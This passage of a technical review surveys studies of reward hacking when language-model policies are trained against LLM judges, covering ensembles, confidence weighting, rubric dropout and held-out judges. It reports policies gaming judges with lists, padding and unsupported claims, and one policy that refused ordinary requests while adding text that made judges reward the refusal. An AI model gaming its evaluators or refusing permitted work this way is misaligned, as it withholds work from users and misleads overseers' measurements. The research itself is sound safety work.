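| Average single model | 1.73 | 1.43 | −1.78 |
| Five with the same pretraining | 2.36 | 1.56 | −1.31 |
| Five with different pretraining | 2.37 | 2.04 | −0.82 |

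The smallest reward models led to over-optimisation even as an ensemble. With a drift penalty ten times as strong, the scores in the last column would be −0.40 for a single model and −0.37 for an ensemble of five models with different pretraining. Weakening the penalty lowered the score by 1.39 points with the single model and 0.45 with the ensemble, so the ensemble prevented about two thirds of the drop.

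Some exploits survived because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue replies were lists. After training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the policy was trained to write accurate news summaries, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the reward models' data, where all the models can make the same mistake.

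LLM judges from different developers differ in training data and design as well as seed, so a mixed panel should be more varied than these ensembles. But the errors of Kohli's nine judges were strongly correlated even across developers, so a policy can probably find exploits that work on a whole panel too.

### Two LLM judges weighted by confidence

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the ratings of two prompted LLM judges. The policy wrote eight answers to each medical or scientific question. Each judge read a rubric and gave every answer a single overall rating, and GRPO updated the policy for 100 steps.

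Their method, RaRE, adds two steps to plain averaging. It gives more weight to a judge that is confident in its rating. A judge assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 5 before it outputs one. RaRE calculates the mean and variance of the rating under these probabilities, and then

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

If judge A is split evenly between ratings of 4 and 5, its mean is 4.5, its variance is 0.25 and its confidence is 0.8. If judge B is split evenly between 1 and 5, its mean is 3, its variance is 4 and its confidence is 0.2. The weighted rating is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.2, compared with 3.75 for the plain mean.

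RaRE also drops answers on which the judges strongly disagree. In the medical runs, the threshold was 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points on a 1–5 scale. If the judges' ratings are further apart than that, the answer receives the average reward of the other answers in its group, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages it. Judges A and B are 1.5 points apart in the example, so RaRE would drop that answer.

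Gemini doesn't give users the probabilities that confidence weighting needs, so the team tested plain averaging with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, and confidence weighting with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. The scores below are for 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, with 95% uncertainty ranges.

| Reward used in training | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | 0.246–0.267 |
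| Gemini | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 |
| DeepSeek | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 |

Without dropping, both pairs did worse than the average of their two judges used separately. Gemini and DeepSeek average 0.317 when used separately, so a developer who picked one of them at random could expect a better policy than one who averaged their ratings. With dropping, both pairs did better than either of their judges alone. The full method beat GPT-4o-mini, the best of five single judges, by 2.5 points. The choice of single judge made a bigger difference than that, with 4.3 points between the best and worst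 of the five.

The two judges cost $4.46 per training run, about a quarter of the $18.42 for GPT-4o, and produced a better policy than GPT-4o's, which scored 0.335. But GPT-4o-mini, which accounted for only $0.99 of the pair's cost, also produced a slightly better policy than GPT-4o when used alone.

### Weaknesses in the RaRE result

The uncertainty ranges show how much the score depends on the choice of test prompts, but not how much it would change if the team repeated the training. The team's tests of different thresholds suggest that this change could be large. In the table below, the first pair's scores come from a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts and the second pair's from half of the full set.

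| Threshold (share of the scale) | Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0.314 | 0.331 |
| 0.15 | 0.251 | Not tested |
| 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.235 |
| 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.365 |
| 0.35 | 0.273 | 0.337 |

With Gemini and DeepSeek, a filter threshold of 0.35 dropped 2% of answers and lowered the score by 4.1 points. A threshold of 0.30 dropped 5% and raised the score by 1.6 points. With the other pair, moving the threshold from 0.25 to 0.30 raised the score by 13 points. These large swings from small threshold changes may be partly due to chance differences between training runs. If so, a lead of 2.5 points could also be due to chance.

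The team chose the threshold for the second pair on half of the HealthBench prompts. On the other half, the full method scored 0.362, so fitting the threshold to particular prompts doesn't explain its lead. This check can't rule out a lucky training run, because the same trained policy appears to have produced both scores.

Neither part of the method reliably helps on its own. Averaging whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and dropping disagreements produced a policy that scored 0.295, well below the policies trained with either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped to identify disagreements, the policy scored 0.342, compared with 0.339 without any dropping. Policies trained with two alternative measures of confidence did worse still, scoring 0.214 and 0.198 on the 1,000-prompt sample, below the untrained policy's 0.266.

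GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so its grades could favour policies trained on its ratings. As a check, GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, graded the same answers. The scores are percentages.

| Training judge or judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, full method | 36.35 | 35.45 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disagreements dropped | 34.68 | 32.18 |
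| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 |
| DeepSeek | 33.81 | 33.15 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 |
| Gemini | 29.64 | 28.45 |

With the new grader, the full method still led the best single judge by 2.3 points. But the pair of Gemini and DeepSeek fell from 0.9 points above DeepSeek alone to 1.0 below it, so the benefit of adding Gemini depended on the grader. The policies trained on ratings from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o lost 3.1 and 5.1 points, while the policy trained on DeepSeek's ratings lost 0.7. GPT-4o-mini therefore probably overrated policies trained on its own ratings or those of a related model.

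GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, can be graded without a judge. On half of these questions, the full method scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, averaged over five training runs. The difference is less than one question and isn't statistically significant. A second test used one trained policy of each kind on all the questions, with the answer options in ten different orders. The full method scored 39.3%, the best single judges 38.4% and the untrained policy 37.0%. The full method's lead over the single judges was again not significant.

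Many of the dropped answers were cases where one judge was more lenient. In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter dropped about 25% of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating for 99.6% of those. One rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The policy's answer argued that overriding it could be justified, and GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The mean of the two ratings is about 3.5. If the other answers in the group averaged 4, training on the mean would discourage this answer, but dropping it prevents that. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can discard cases where only one judge detects a safety problem.

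Some faults appeared with every judge. For the four single judges with reported answer lengths, the trained policies wrote answers 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as the untrained policy's. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a direct penalty for length more than halved the average length and raised the score on the 1,000-prompt sample from 0.296 to 0.314. Some of that gain may come from the test's length limit, which cut off long answers. On 132 prompts about emergencies, all seven trained policies in the team's breakdown, including the two trained with ensembles, did worse than the untrained one.

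All these comparisons measure the policy's quality at the end of training. They don't track whether the judges' scores rose faster than an outside grader's, so they don't show whether RaRE slowed reward hacking or only gave the policy a more informative reward.

### Drawing a reward model at random

A randomly drawn judge and a fixed average give the policy the same expected reward when raw scores are used directly, but the results of training may still differ. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. The policy, Llama-3-8B, wrote 30 answers to each prompt. Reward models scored the answers, and the team trained the policy on pairs of answers to prefer the better one in each. For each batch of prompts, the random version drew one of the four reward models with equal probability. The table shows the policy's accuracy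 on commonsense questions (StrategyQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Reward used in training | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, average of four runs | 82.62 | 71.57 | 66.67 | 73.62 |
| One model, top of a public ranking | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| Mean score of all four | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
| Pairs on which the four agree most | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
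| Random model for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| Models in a fixed order | 83.90 | 72.94 | 68.02 | 74.95 |
| Adaptive choice (LASeR) | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |

Random selection beat the mean score on all three tasks, by 1.1 points on average, and needed one reward model per answer instead of four. A fixed order did about as well as random selection. The published accuracies have no uncertainty ranges, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

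The mean may have done badly because reward models with widely spread scores dominated it, which can't happen when one model ranks the answers by itself. Selecting the pairs on which the models agreed most also avoids this problem, and it beat random selection by 0.7 points. So random selection's advantage over the mean is not good evidence that randomness itself helps.

The results on other tasks were less favourable to random selection. On open-ended chat, with GPT-4o as the judge, LASeR beat the policy trained with random selection 78% of the time and the policy trained on the mean 73% of the time, which suggests indirectly that the mean did slightly better than random selection. In best-of-N selection on long documents, random selection scored higher than the mean on single-document questions (34.8 against 34.5), but lower on multi-document questions (35.2 against 35.5) and summaries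 (31.6 against 32.4).

None of these tests measured how reward hacking grew. They also used reward models, so the results may not apply to prompted LLM judges.

LASeR's adaptive rule did best, but it may be easier to exploit. It favours reward models whose preferences the policy learns easily, as measured by the training loss, while occasionally trying the others. A reward model that mostly scores long answers highly could be very easy to learn from, so the rule could favour it. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, start with labelled data on which reward models are reliable for which questions. Their method then chooses one model for each pair of answers and updates its estimates during training. They report better results than single models, ensembles and LASeR on both chat and reasoning tests. Both methods aim to find the best reward model for each task, so their success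 doesn't show that choosing reward models uniformly at random would work.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a prompted LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, judged a random share of the training samples and a reward model judged the rest. The trained policy scored 26.5% on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard when R1 judged 6.4% of the samples, 27.7% at 9.3% and 28.5% at 17.5%. The rise may simply reflect more use of a stronger judge. Sending R1 the samples the reward model was uncertain about generally worked better than sending it random ones.

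These trials don't settle how random draws from a set of LLM judges compare with a fixed average of the same judges. A study would need to test both, with an outside grader checking the policy throughout training. The time that judge calls take may discourage such work. The documentation of *AgentTune*, the toolkit that randomly rewords its judge's prompt, recommends the judge mainly for evaluation, because calling it for every answer in training adds a long delay for little benefit.

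### Randomising the criteria instead of the judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked reward hacking while randomising which rubric criteria counted towards the reward. GPT-4o-mini checked every criterion. At each training step, a program then dropped about 30% or 50% of the criteria at random, keeping at least three, and calculated the reward from the rest. It scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so that no answer could beat another just because its hardest criteria had been dropped.

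Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Without dropout, both judges' scores for an 8B policy trained on medical questions rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. For the policy trained on science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

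The table gives Claude's average score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. It changed the peak much less, so it mainly slowed the decline. With 50% dropout, the 8B science policy's score fell 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, the average gap between the judges late in training shrank only from 40.3 to 38.4 points.

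Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the best late-training average with dropout. But a developer needs a stronger judge or human graders to find that peak, while dropout needs no extra judge calls.

Most of these results come from one training run each. The exception is the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout, which the team trained twice. It scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the repeat showed no benefit. The 8B science policy's gains of 6 to 7 points are less likely to be due to chance, but the smaller gains in medicine may not be real.

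### What rubric dropout suggests about random judges

Scoring every criterion is like averaging a fixed panel of judges, and scoring a random selection of criteria (dropout) is like drawing judges at random. Yang, Guo and colleagues prove that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout multiplies every answer's expected advantage by the same factor. Dropout therefore doesn't change which answers the training favours on average, so any benefit must come from the added noise or its interaction with the rescaling. They also show that the noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

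Suppose that, on a panel of five judges, a stock phrase raises only judge A's score, by 5 points, while a real improvement raises every judge's score by 1 point. Both raise the mean by 1 point, so training on the mean rewards them equally. If one judge is drawn at random each time, the improvement always adds 1 point, but the phrase adds 5 points a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. If this noise slows learning, the policy will pick up the improvement sooner. Yang, Guo and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation for their results. The phrase still has the same expected reward as the improvement, so the policy may learn it eventually.

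Drawing one judge at random from a panel of five leaves out 80% of the panel, compared with the 60% of criteria randomly dropped in some of the 8B medical runs. Dropping that many criteria lowered Claude's late score to 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 without dropout. The team thinks the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. This may be less of a problem with judges, since each one can assess the whole answer.

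The rubric dropout experiment also can't show how a policy responds when the judge changes. GPT-4o-mini checked the criteria at every step, so its general biases were always part of the reward. The experiment tested exploits tied to particular criteria, not the judge-specific exploits that randomising judges would need to counter.

Overlapping criteria weakened dropout, and overlapping preferences among judges would weaken random judging in the same way. If two criteria reward the same shortcut and each is dropped independently with 50% probability, the shortcut goes unrewarded only 25% of the time. Dropping them together raises this to 50%. The team grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which raised Claude's late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. However, the largest gain came from comparing the later of two runs for each method, and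 ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier runs.

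## Tests of trained models on judges they were not optimised against

A held-out judge scores a policy but plays no part in training or selecting it. A gain that disappears under such a judge probably came from the training judge's quirks, while one that remains may be real or may exploit a bias that both judges share. In one experiment from March 2026, a policy that had stopped doing its tasks still got high scores from its training judge, a larger reference judge and the judge of a public benchmark.

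The table shows three policies that each gain 2 points with the training judge, for different reasons.

| Points gained from | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared bias | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Training judge's own bias | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Training judge's score** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Held-out judge's score** | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The held-out judge exposes policy 1 but can't distinguish policy 2 from policy 3 without outside evidence. A held-out judge that is weaker than the training judge may also miss a real improvement, so the lack of a measured gain doesn't prove reward hacking.

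Exploits found against stronger judges may be more likely to work on other judges. Wang had Llama-3.2-3B, a judge from another family, grade wrong mathematics solutions that had fooled Qwen judges during training. Solutions that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled Llama. For these, Wang's measure of transfer, which is near zero when exploits don't transfer, was 0.05 in one case and −0.18 in the other. For solutions that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges, it was between 0.07 and 0.36. The highest figure may be inflated, because some of the solutions counted as fooling the 7B judge were correct answers that the checking program had misread.

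### Three outside judges check a rubric-trained policy

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with a single judge checking each answer against a rubric. They compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but had no influence on training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

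Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. All three panel judges reject the first, two of them reject the second, and none rejects the third. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%, because only a unanimous rejection counts.

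| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The rate would be above zero even without any hacking. A judge with inconsistent verdicts on a criterion may reject it at one check and credit it at the next, even if the policy hasn't changed. These chance credits make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows, so they could explain part of the rise with GPT-4o-mini.

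Two other measurements also suggest hacking, though training with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, still improved the policy on both. In medicine, the panel's score for this policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the same policy rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. A developer who watched only GPT-4o-mini's score would have trained for too long.

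When the team repeated the medical run with larger policies (14B and 32B) and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The team trained each configuration only once, so the similar results across sizes are the best evidence that the rise wasn't a chance result of a single run.

### How far to trust the outside panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 100. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

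On this test, the strong training judge was as accurate as the judges that checked it, so some of the 15 to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. But the experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, so the test doesn't show how accurate the judges are on answers from a policy trained to satisfy one of them.

The panel could also have missed some exploits. Counting a case only when every panel member rejects the answer makes each recorded case more convincing, but it excludes any exploit that fools even one member. GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both training judges, so it may be fooled by the same exploits, and these would be left out of the exploitation rate even if Gemini and Claude both rejected the answers.

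The weak judge gave about seven times as many credits that were unanimously rejected as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges. Of the 53,447 cases, 36% involved criteria with several parts, such as a drug and its dose, where the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or any mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

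These proportions suggest that the two judges had similar weaknesses, though not necessarily on the same answers. If one judge overlooks a missing dose in one answer and the other does so in a different answer, using both would still help. The categories are also broad, and both training judges are OpenAI models, so the similarity may not extend to judges from other developers.

### The same judges without the rubric

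Changing the judge doesn't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare the original medical policy with the version trained using GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%.

The judges also rated both policies' answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

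| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to errors or other faults it should avoid. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding facts and disclaimers, and it lost little if some were wrong or irrelevant. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

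Training with a better judge made the overall rating fall less, but it still fell. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

The ratings without a rubric aren't neutral either, because the judges were told to look closely for false claims and mark down padding. A long answer with a few errors was therefore bound to do badly. There were no human ratings to show which comparison was closer to real quality. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This is consistent with the original rubrics penalising too little, but HealthBench also differs in its questions and in who wrote its rubrics.

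If the training judge and the held-out judge follow the same rubric, both will reward answers that exploit its gaps, even if the judges' own preferences are unrelated. A held-out test therefore needs a different rubric as well as a different judge.

### An exploit that worked on held-out judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against. The reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9. The team then trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its judgments. Non-reasoning judges learned only to predict its scores, while reasoning judges also learned to imitate its reasoning.

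Policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed a familiar pattern. They eventually received almost perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the held-out reference judge rose at first and then collapsed, which in this case was a clear warning. Using a larger judge for training delayed the collapse, and a penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it.

For policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising and then jumped after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The team inspected roughly 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge. All of them refused ordinary requests and added text that led judges to reward the refusal. The reference judge kept giving such answers high scores even after the team rewrote its instructions several times to warn against this.

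The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with different questions, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, more than GPT-4.1's own 78.6%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts, which are mostly about programming and mathematics. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, learned a similar trick and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

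Testing the judges on fixed answers did not reveal how differently they would perform in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet scores from the reference judge collapsed for policies trained with the 14B judge and were high for policies trained with the 4B judge.

### How independent the three judges were

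GPT-4.1 was connected to the training judge through the reference judge. The training judge had learned from the reference judge's scores and reasoning, and OpenAI made both the reference judge and GPT-4.1. Arena-Hard's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, would have been a more independent test, but the team chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

Learning the reference judge's reasoning seems to have mattered. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained other reasoning judges on the reference judge's scores alone. The new 4B judge agreed with the reference judge almost as well as the original 4B judge had (85.1 compared with 85.9). Yet the reference judge's scores for policies trained with the new judges collapsed, as they had for policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

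One explanation is that a judge that imitates another's reasoning also picks up its blind spots, so an exploit that works on one works on both. Another is that the imitating judge was harder to fool, so the only exploits left were strong enough to fool other judges too. Wang's results with larger judges fit the second explanation, but neither experiment separates the two. If the first is right, a more independent held-out judge would be a good remedy, but if the second is right, even an independent judge would become less reliable as training judges improve.

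Success on Arena-Hard also depended on the starting model, as policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not match Llama's scores there. The experiment therefore shows that an exploit can work on several judges, but not how often this happens or whether a judge from another developer would have detected it.

### Hypotheses that a table can check

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared judges' ratings with exact answers. Language models proposed hypotheses about neural network design, for example that changing one operation helps more when a certain connection is missing. Two public benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, list the measured performance of every design they cover, so a program can check whether each hypothesis is true.

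An optimiser repeatedly rewrote Claude Sonnet 5.5's instructions and working steps to raise the ratings that a Claude Opus 5.5 judge gave its hypotheses. The judge gave up to 10 points each for novelty and quality. Yang and Shi then tested the final instructions and steps with three models on both benchmarks. Before the test, they wrote down that they expected ratings to rise and the share of true hypotheses to fall. A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the optimisation, rated the same hypotheses.

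The table compares the optimised version with a plain request for ten hypotheses. The Opus column comes from a repeat of the original judging.

| Benchmark and model | True hypotheses | Opus total | GPT novelty | GPT quality | GPT total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | 79% → 43% | +0.67 | +0.83 | −0.79 | +0.04 |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 87% → 28% | +0.62 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
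| NAS-Bench-201, GPT | 69% → 26% | +0.67 | +1.08 | −0.75 | +0.33 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 82% → 43% | +1.42 | +0.88 | −0.58 | +0.29 |
| HPOBench, Opus | 90% → 42% | +1.92 | +0.88 | −0.54 | +0.33 |
| HPOBench, GPT | 89% → 35% | +0.46 | +0.88 | −0.54 | +0.33 |

GPT's total score hardly changed, which correctly suggests that much of the gain was specific to Opus. But the total did not reflect the fall in the share of true hypotheses, which was about half or more. GPT's quality rating fell in all six cases, and its higher novelty rating offset the loss. A panel that averaged the two judges' totals would have scored the optimised version higher every time.

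This is partly because the judges were asked whether experts would find the hypotheses surprising. The optimised version avoided two kinds of hypothesis because experts would find them obvious, but those were also the kinds most often true. As with the medical rubrics, a second judge given the same instructions rewarded the same mistake. Reporting novelty and quality separately would have revealed the mistake, at least to an evaluator who cared more about quality.

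The evidence comes from a single optimisation run, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. Among HPOBench hypotheses of the same kind, 80 to 96% were true with the plain request and 35 to 43% with the optimised version, so a change in the kind of hypothesis doesn't fully explain the loss there.

### Preferences hidden in a judge's scores

A judge can also pass on a preference that doesn't show in the answers it grades. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge's instructions or earlier training made it prefer one animal, such as elephants, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. A matching run used a judge that preferred a different animal. Kim and Choi then measured whether each trained model came to favour its own judge's animal.

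When the judge was built on the policy's own base model, the preference carried over in 18 of 46 settings, though one of these did not meet the stricter statistical threshold. The effect was small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the two policies. The animals named in sampled answers changed in only two of the twelve settings where Kim and Choi tested this.

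With a judge from the other model family, the preference still affected the scores in 45 of 46 settings, but Kim and Choi didn't detect a transfer to the policy in any of them. They also found no transfer in 16 tests with larger judges, some of them from the policy's own family. The larger judges and those from the other family also favoured one animal, but they gave higher scores to different lists, and rewarding those lists didn't move the policy in the same direction. The tests may have missed small effects, but the average effect across all settings was clearly weaker with the other family's judges.

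In two settings, Kim and Choi also trained both policies on the mean of the two judges' scores. The difference between the policies disappeared, while each policy changed as much overall as before. This setup resembles averaging a panel whose members have different preferences. The result was almost guaranteed because both policies now had the same reward. The comparison also couldn't have detected a preference that the judges shared.

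The same method worked for some less harmless traits. Judges that favoured harsh or rude answers scored only lists of syllables or numbers, but training on their scores changed how some Qwen policies described their own manner. The policies' implied choices shifted by at most one percentage point.

A held-out judge that graded the lists would have found nothing wrong with them. To detect such a transfer, evaluators need to ask questions on subjects outside the training task and compare the policy with one trained on a different judge. The judges here scored text by its probability instead of writing out a rating, so it isn't clear how much of this transfer would happen in ordinary training. Still, the results are a reason to avoid judges built on the policy's own base model.

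### Reusing a held-out panel

Once a developer uses a held-out panel to choose between policies, the panel becomes part of the optimisation. This is best-of-N selection applied to policies instead of answers. If 20 policies are equally good and the panel's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring policy's score will overstate its quality by 1.9 points on average. Checkpoints from a single training run resemble one another, so choosing among them does less harm than choosing among unrelated policies.

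If the panel is biased towards one version's style, more answers or new questions won't correct the choice between versions. A developer who changes a prompt, a penalty or a stopping point whenever the panel's score falls will also end up with a policy that fits the panel's biases, though more slowly than by training on its scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to decide, without using the panel, when to stop training. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in view. The method then calculates how much less probable those answers are under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being given it. In all four main runs, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every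 run, even when the panel's score had already begun to fall.

This would let a developer save the panel for a final test, but it can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't cover. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving by this measure while its answers became longer and less accurate.

Dividing a pool of judges into a training panel and a held-out panel provides less independence than the separate names suggest. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ and equal variance, the correlation between the average errors of two panels of k judges each is

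k × φ / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With the correlation of 0.391 between judges that Kohli measured, the expected correlation between two panels' average scores is 0.39 for one judge against one, 0.66 for three against three and 0.72 for four against four. A bigger held-out panel gives a steadier score but is no better at exposing a bias that the training panel also has.

Reading a random sample of answers can catch the most blatant exploits with little effort. If 10% of a policy's answers contain one, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time. This would have exposed the refusals on Arena-Hard at once. It works less well for long medical answers, because a reader without medical training may not notice a false claim.
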